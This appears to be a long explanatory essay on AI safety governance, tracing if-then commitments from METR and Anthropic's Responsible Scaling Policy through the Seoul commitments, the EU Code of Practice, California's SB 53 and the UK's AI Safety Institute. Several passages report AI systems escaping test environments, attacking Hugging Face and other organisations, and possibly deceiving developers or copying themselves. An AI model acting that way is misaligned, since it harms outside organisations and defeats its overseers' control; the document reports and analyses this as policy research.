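OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta", in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would not release a model that scored high or critical with protections in place, and would not further develop one that scored critical.

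Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which listed "critical capability levels", such as significantly helping a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and a range of protections. But as Karnofsky notes in his Carnegie Endowment paper, the framework did not specify which protections went with which level. The company would decide case by case. If a model's capabilities got ahead of the protections, Google would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", for example more precise early-warning tests. Because Google could respond to a worrying test result by designing another test, its promise is considerably weaker than the other two.

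### One text for optimists and pessimists

The main argument for if-then commitments is that people can agree on them now while disagreeing about how close the danger is. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the protections to take effect then, while someone who thinks such models are decades away expects to pay for little more than some tests. METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, although it noted that this depended on the tests being accurate enough.

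Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, used the idea to argue against campaigners who wanted an immediate pause. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he complained that the campaigners had no coherent policy position, and said that good scaling policies were a concrete proposal that public support could help establish.

Critics replied that the companies were writing their own rules. Writers on the forum LessWrong argued over this in several long posts that October, which *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) collects on one page. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, called the policies "risk management done wrong". He argued that other dangerous industries start by deciding how much risk is acceptable, and that the companies had not done so.

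In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that good policies could greatly reduce the risk and would make effective regulation easier to pass, but could not replace regulation. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce the risk further if the world were united behind it, which it was not. Karnofsky wrote at about the same time that he would have the world pause if it were up to him. METR revised its proposal that month to add that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, after readers worried that it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation.

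Vague tripwires are another problem. OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" and Anthropic's to a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe, and two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model met either description. Karnofsky suggested that each tripwire come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run within about a year. For the weapons tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, the developer should act as though the model had crossed the tripwire.

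Competition is harder to deal with, because a company that stops may let one that doesn't take the lead. METR suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if other companies' progress made the risk unacceptably high and the developer had exhausted every alternative, including intensive campaigning for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky added that almost any attempt to reduce the risks of AI would put careful developers at a disadvantage if others ignored it. He is right, but this is more a reason to enforce the commitments than a defence of leaving them unenforced.

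### The first threshold

Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In 2023 its models were at ASL-2. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself.

Anthropic broke a few of its own rules in the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. The company reported these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six.

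In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time. It could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping a novice make a weapon was low, though it had not found that the model could do this. The company added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan the model's requests and answers for dangerous content. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes very large files such as model weights harder to steal.

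This is the clearest case of an if-then commitment working as designed. Karnofsky, who was advising on the policy inside the company, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks in this area without something very like the policy, because the work required help from many teams that had other priorities. He is less sure that it was worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on stolen weights drew attention away from routine security. He helped to invent the policy and so has reason to praise it, but his doubts make the praise easier to believe.

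Anthropic had loosened several related promises before they could constrain it. Originally, a model that succeeded at half of a set of self-copying tasks would have required ASL-3 protections, but in October 2024 the company decided that this result would only prompt further tests. It had also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and it dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before activating ASL-3. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, for instance that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct levels, and in March it also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. But the ASL-3 standard did not bind the company tightly, since the company could change it in the same month it came into force.

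The next threshold in the 2025 policy, a model that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, was harder to judge. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it liked. As a precaution, it published the sabotage report that METR later reviewed.

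### Anthropic's policy in 2023 and 2026

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The table compares the first version with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as amended that July. "Highly capable" models are those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Clause | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training or delay release whenever protections fall behind capabilities | For highly capable models, delay if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all competitors with such models have strong protections that it has not yet matched; otherwise optional |
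| Other companies' models | A competitor's dangerous model does not make a dangerous Claude acceptable | Anthropic may argue that its models add little to risks that others already pose, if the board and the trust approve |
| Emergencies | Loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe | No separate clause |
| Testing | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus extra analysis of significantly more capable models |
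| Future protections | Define the next level before training models that need the current one | Keep at least ASL-3 protections; recommend stronger ones to the whole industry |
| Money | Manage finances so that the company can afford a pause | No such promise |
| Outside review | Publish test results where possible | Outside review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, and a yearly check on procedures |
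| Changing the policy | The board approves, after consulting the trust | Same |

The pause clause changed most. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate protections in place. The 2026 policy replaces that sentence with two situations in which Anthropic must delay, both of which require strong evidence about competitors that the company says it will often lack. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, although this had never been in question.

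Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025. He says that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, and that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that they were firmer. His account fits METR's escape clause and the policy's October 2024 version, which let the company lower its protections if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass a threshold. It fits the 2023 text less well, because that text allowed routine updates but made an exception for competitors only in an extreme emergency. Readers who took the pause in that text as a firm promise were therefore reading it correctly.

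### Why the company changed its mind

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial, close to Karnofsky's limit eval, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act, but this "zone of ambiguity" left it without such evidence.

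The second reason was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that one company alone might not be able to achieve the protections for later levels. RAND has described a security standard that would stop the most capable state hackers, and says nobody can currently meet it.

Karnofsky also says that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise would have forced the company to stop while its competitors carried on. He thinks the company made no unreasonable judgments as a result. Although the pause clause got the most attention in 2023, he says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the original project, and he doesn't believe any leading developer would carry one out alone.

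Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but then warmed to it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and fear other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They argue that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and assesses its own work. But Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, and its Risk Reports cover internal models that the public can't use. They conclude that an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it would have broken.

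Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He summarised the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did so first, and reported that some people now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

Both sides have a point, and they are judging different things. The policy failed as a way of stopping a company, and did so before anyone could test it, but it has continued to work reasonably well as a way of making a company build protections. The new version includes a public list of goals, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one of them almost three months early. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, meant to rival the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them.

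### November 2026

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a 10 November 2026 filing for its planned stock market listing that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. The company defines this threshold partly as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It based its judgement on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

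Karnofsky believed that crossing a very similar line under the old policy would have required a pause or a drastic slowdown. In 2026, crossing the line required work on security, more complete records of AI development, and systematic checks on how Claude behaves. This supports his prediction that a company would find it easier to admit to a dangerous capability if the admission had milder consequences. It also confirms the critics' fear that a company could cross such a line and continue development.

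On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The 2023 policy used the same reasoning, but its promise to pause covered training as well as release. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current. The company had not written the pause into its policy, so it could resume releases without asking the board to change the text.

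## From company promises to the Seoul commitments and to law

METR published its proposal for if-then commitments on 26 September 2023. A month later, a British government paper described the same idea. By the end of September 2025, twenty companies had promised the British and South Korean governments that they would write policies based on it. The European Union had also built the idea into the guidance for its AI Act, and California had passed a law that lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own policy.

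### A request from London

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park that November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had done so by 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's list of the policies also includes one from the start-up Inflection.

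Six of the nine areas in the request repeated promises that companies had made at the White House in July, such as outside testing and protecting model weights. The first area on the list, "responsible capability scaling", was not among the July promises and is METR's idea under almost the same name. If Donelan's original request already listed all nine areas, officials either took up the idea within days of its publication or had heard about it beforehand.

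The UK government explained what it meant in a companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). A company would set risk thresholds, commit in advance to specific protections at each one, and prepare to pause if it reached a threshold without those protections. The paper also suggested testing for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term taken from METR's experiments. The government wrote that it had worked on the paper with research institutes, companies and civil society, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

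The paper went further than the company policies of the time. It proposed thresholds so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached one, which would have addressed critics' complaints about vague tripwires. It also proposed that companies tell the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before release. None of this was compulsory. The government called the paper a snapshot of current thinking and said that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

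### Sixteen signatures in Seoul

At their AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments turned the menu into the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nine of the companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

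*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight clauses. Clauses I to IV contain the if-then commitment. A company assesses the risks of its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds for intolerable risk, explains how it will keep risks below them, and says what it will do if a model exceeds them. Under clause V it keeps improving how it does this work, and under clause VI it assigns staff and resources to it. Under clause VII it publishes how it is carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Under clause VIII it explains how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

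The core of the text combines the company policies that existed by then with the British paper.

| | Company policies before Seoul | UK paper, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's risk ratings, Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" | Thresholds that "limit the level of risk accepted" | Thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" |
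| Protections | Anthropic sets out protections for each level | "Pre-commit to specific additional mitigations at each risk threshold" | Say "how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" |
| Stopping | Anthropic pauses if protections fall behind; OpenAI stops development at a "critical" rating | "Make preparations to pause development and/or deployment" | "In the extreme", agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |

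The Seoul text is firmer about stopping than the British paper, which called only for preparations to stop. Under the Seoul text, companies judge a model by the risk that remains after they have added protections, as in OpenAI's framework. The text is looser on the other points. The British wanted companies to name their protections in advance, while the Seoul clause lets them describe how they will choose them. A threshold can rest on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or several other things, so every existing company policy fitted the definition. Companies may also change their approach if they publish the reasons.

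Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired a scientific report for the summit, welcomed the promises but told Tech Monitor that regulation would "obviously have to" accompany them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reported that four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test models before release. According to Politico, three of them had not yet done so by late April, which gave some reason to doubt the new promises.

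### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined the commitments after the Seoul summit, apparently Nvidia, the American coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

In mid-March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul. The others came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, whose document was still a draft. The six signatories that had published nothing were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a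 framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

The list had the same twelve names in December 2025, and GovAI still counted twelve companies in March 2026. So nine companies wrote a framework in the ten months between Seoul and METR's March 2025 list, and apparently none did in the following year. The deadline probably had an effect, but the companies that missed it were under little pressure to catch up afterwards. One of them was Mistral, the best-known AI developer in France, which hosted the Paris summit.

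Publishing a document was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' pledges, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is more detailed. The table matches METR's counts to the Seoul clauses they seem to relate to.

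| Seoul clause | Element METR looked for | Frameworks that have it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| II | Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| III | Security for model weights | 11 of 12 | Naver |
| III | Safeguards on released models | 12 of 12 | None |
| IV | Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
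| IV | Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Clause IV applied to all the signatories, but fewer than a third had conditions for halting both release and development. These six companies were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Even these counts are generous, because METR recorded whether a framework contained an element, not how strict it was. It credited Google DeepMind with conditions for halting, though the company can proceed if it decides the benefits of openly releasing a model outweigh the risks. OpenAI's chief executive can accept "any residual risks" and release a model. METR also counted Anthropic's policy as it stood before the company weakened its pause clause in February 2026.

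xAI's framework is unusual because it gives numbers. The company will release a model if it answers fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider could check both figures, as the British paper had wanted. But a model that lies in 49% of the test cases would pass, so a measurable threshold isn't necessarily a demanding one.

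METR's counts are compatible with SaferAI's low ratings, in which the best company scored 35%. Most frameworks have the right headings, but the companies often promise little under them.

### Europe writes down a stopping rule

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, supplies that detail. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, by METR's Kodama and Chen (2026), explains how the two fit together. Signing the Code is optional, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Act itself binds every company that offers a model in the EU that is above the Act's compute threshold, unless the Commission's AI Office grants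 a waiver.

A signatory must adopt a safety framework and carry it out. It must define measurable tiers of risk based at least partly on what its models can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. This prevents a company from running out of thresholds, which Anthropic had promised to avoid until it dropped that promise in March 2025.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories also "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they expect the risks to become unacceptable soon, they must deal with them first. This rule is clause IV of the Seoul text without the words "in the extreme". Each company still judges the risks by criteria it wrote, but the AI Office can now question the result.

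Other parts of the Code are more specific than anything companies promised in Seoul. Independent evaluators must examine each new frontier model unless it is as safe as one already assessed, and the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days before release. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. It must also guard against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

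### The first questions from the AI Office

Signatories were supposed to follow the Code from August 2025, but for a year nobody could punish them for ignoring it. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

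There were already incidents to investigate with these powers. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

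Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined a company or restricted a model under the new powers.

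The companies may have a good defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

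The dispute also affects the stopping rule. Measure 4.2 covers development as well as sale, and the Seoul commitments covered a model's whole life, including training. If the lawyers are right, Europe has a legal basis for enforcing that promise only in the later stages, and a model could do serious damage inside or outside the company before the Act applied to it.

### California enforces what companies write

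California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener said in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the new provisions drew on the recommendations of an expert group Newsom had convened, which took a "trust, but verify" approach. Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

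The strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, the protections it applies, how outsiders check them, and how it considers all this when deciding whether to release a model or use it heavily inside the company. The law does not set the thresholds or require the developer to stop when a model crosses one.

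California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It can therefore enforce a promise to stop only if the framework contains one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the largest fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The maximum European fine is at least fifteen times as high.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a more detailed framework than California's law and gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report incidents. Kodama and Chen write that the two laws are otherwise much alike. Illinois has also passed a law, and the American Enterprise Institute describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

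| | Must have a framework | Must follow it | Must stop at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Promised | Promised | Promised, "in the extreme" |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the company signed | Yes | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Yes | Only if its own framework says so |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, in more detail | Much as in California | Much as in California |

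SB 53 was stronger in earlier drafts. An analysis for the California Assembly lists changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue limit from $100 million. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

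Because audits were cut from the law, officials have few ways of learning that a company has broken its framework. The advocacy group ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). The law does protect whistleblowers, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

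The compute limit has held up less well. If Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training compute is right, most of the company's 2026 models fall below the limit, so they are probably not frontier models under the law, and the duty to have a framework does not apply to them. Anthropic's own policy covers them anyway, but California could not require another company to do the same.

The escape of OpenAI's agents exposed another gap. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which Wiener called a mistake. The law's list of incidents that companies must report may be why. It includes deaths and injuries from loss of control, catastrophes, and models that deceive their developers to get around controls. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone does not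 clearly fit any of these categories.

California is still working out how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. If officials accept any framework that mentions the required subjects, the law will add little to what the largest companies were already publishing.

### Did the promises help the laws or weaken them?

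Christiano predicted in 2023 that good company policies would make regulation easier to pass. The European Code and SB 53 partly support this prediction. Both use the structure of the company policies, and most of the large American developers already had a framework by the time California legislators wrote SB 53. It is easier to require a document that companies have already written. But SB 53 was also much weaker than the bill that Newsom vetoed, which may explain why it became law just as well.

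Critics feared that the promises would delay regulation by giving governments an excuse to wait. The best evidence for this comes from Britain. When Computer Weekly asked in May 2024 when the government would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Europe and California didn't wait to see whether the companies kept their promises. European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act five months before Seoul, and the California legislature passed SB 1047 later in 2024.

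The complaint that the promises fixed a weak standard is harder to answer, at least in California. A law that enforces whatever a company has written gives the company a reason to promise less. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its firm promise to pause. The law probably wasn't the cause, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, months before Wiener announced the expanded bill. But if Anthropic had kept the old wording and then broken it, California could have fined the company, and other developers' lawyers can see that risk too. Europe avoided much of this problem by stating in the Code what a framework must contain.

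Some of the people who promoted if-then commitments had hoped for much more than a reporting law. *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of LessWrong posts by someone who had worked on METR's original proposal, describes the plan as its author understood it in mid-2024. In this account, an immediate halt to AI development was politically impossible, but companies might accept conditional promises that would produce pauses once the danger was obvious. Researchers would use the extra time, and help from fairly capable AI systems, to solve the problems they could not solve alone. A commenter objected that this was the plan of one circle, based at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, and that others in the field had been working on alternatives.

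The second part of *Have we already lost?* concludes that voluntary commitments by individual companies "seem unlikely to hold". METR had written in 2023 that the world should expect to "halt AI development in cases where we do see dangerous capabilities". Instead, most companies that followed Anthropic wrote looser policies, xAI had plausibly already broken its own, and Anthropic had relaxed its policy, which was the strictest. *Have we already lost?* also says that many of the policies never mention withdrawing a model. METR's count is more favorable, with nine of twelve policies giving conditions for not releasing a model, though withdrawing one from paying customers is harder.

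The author still answers no to the question in the title, partly because governments outside the United States now seem more likely to have some influence over how AI develops. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic six months later are modest evidence for that. An American company can change what California can hold it to by rewriting its own safety policy, but it has no such control over the European Code.

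## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI safety institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute was the first government body dedicated to testing advanced AI models. It started in the spring of 2023 as a plan to get British businesses and public services using AI, and eight months later it had become the world's first AI safety institute. It is older than the European Commission's AI Office but lacks the Commission's powers to demand documents from AI companies, restrict their models and fine them.

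### A taskforce to spread AI

In March 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in an update to its foreign and defence strategy. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT.) On 24 April, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan announced its funding in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They wanted to give Britain its own AI capability, get businesses and public services using AI, and make the country a "global standard bearer for AI safety".

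Most of the release was about economic growth. Sunak and Donelan planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, and they expected the first pilot projects within six months. They hoped for faster medical diagnoses and more free time for teachers, and cited research suggesting that wide use of the technology could triple national productivity growth. Donelan promised that the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, but her reason was that the public and businesses would not adopt AI until they trusted it. The AI Council, outside experts who advised ministers, made a similar case for building up the British AI industry in a paper on foundation models at about this time.

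Ministers modelled the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence attribute that unit's success to measurable aims, such as delivering a certain number of doses by a set date, and to unusual powers. The unit had its own protected budget, fast approval from ministers, authority across several departments, and permission to make risky bets.

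The AI taskforce got an outside chair who reported to the prime minister, and the freedom to hire and decide quickly. But it had no output as easy to count as vaccine doses, and the Treasury's normal spending controls still applied to it. Drug companies had good reason to please the Vaccine Taskforce, which was a customer with a great deal of money, whereas the AI taskforce was about to ask AI companies for a favour.

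### How safety became the main job

In mid-April, the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), an essay by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. Hogarth called for significant regulation and a plan to turn the leading companies into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments share. He urged officials to question company chiefs under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI, and to ask them to disclose every security problem they had found in testing. He thought it would probably take a catastrophe "to wake up the public and governments".

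About nine weeks later he was running the taskforce, although no catastrophe had occurred. ChatGPT had brought AI to the attention of prime ministers, and in March an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, Sunak had met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street.

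TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting from the accounts of two people who knew about it. After some polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks and why they had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement appeared on 30 May, about a week after the meeting, so Sunak must have heard of it in advance if the two sources have the order right. He invited the three men to a summit in November, and each agreed to let the taskforce test his company's models before release.

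Sunak announced the promise of "early or priority access" at a technology conference on 12 June. Six days later the government appointed Hogarth. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research before the summit had become a key focus, and ministers no longer mentioned the public-service pilots. Hogarth, who had owned a small stake in Anthropic, agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe.

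Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the main AI companies, was closely involved throughout. According to TIME, he helped design the taskforce that spring. He had noticed that governments had established ways of talking to each other but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, and thought he could fill that gap.

Clifford gave his account of the reasoning to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that November (*Oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, reportedly for about $60 million, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody could tell beforehand what those models would be able to do. Sunak had concluded that 2023 was "the calm before the storm". Clifford was explaining his own project, and he did not mention that a prime minister benefits from leading the world on an issue.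 Sunak was open about that motive, telling the June conference that leading on AI "also means leading on AI safety".

### One researcher in a department of 1,500

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants when Hogarth arrived in June. One of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher with three years' experience. He had paused his PhD to join in April.

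Hogarth told this story in his first progress report, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published on 7 September, the day it took that name. Its old name described a type of technology that the government wanted more of. Ministers told the UK Parliament that by renaming the taskforce they were "explicitly acknowledging its role in evaluating risk".

By then, Hogarth had a team with 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, recruited in 11 weeks. Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years by the end of October, up from three originally. He hired from DeepMind, Microsoft and small American nonprofits that worked on AI safety. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, joined to manage the civil servants.

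Hogarth's choice of advisers and partners is the best evidence that earlier research shaped the new body. Paul Christiano, whose organisation had tested GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself, joined the advisory board, along with Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. ARC Evals and RAND became partners and agreed to help assess risks before the summit, as did the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement that worried Sunak. The board also included a family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard, to represent people who might use AI in their daily work. Her appointment was one of the few remaining signs of the taskforce's original purpose.

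### Bletchley Park

Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. All 28 countries attending, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Clifford told the committee a week later that the declaration was a statement of views and created no formal obligations. He also said that back in the summer, his team would probably have been satisfied with just getting AI safety onto the international agenda.

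The governments also agreed to commission a scientific report on the state of AI, led by Bengio. On the second day, Sunak chaired a separate session on model testing, attended by allied countries but not China. Nine companies took part: the seven that had made promises at the White House in July, Mistral, and Elon Musk's xAI. They agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme dangers before releasing them.

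People at the summit disagreed about what the danger was. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" between three analyses of the problem, with people who feared human extinction at one end. Testing could appeal to people in any of these camps, since a minister who doubts that AI could ever escape human control may still want to know whether it can help a terrorist.

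At the summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into a lasting AI Safety Institute, still chaired by Hogarth. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was "to minimise surprise" from advances in AI. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told the committee that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next (about £50 million a year), and that the government would keep funding it at this level until the end of the decade.

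### What earlier papers had proposed

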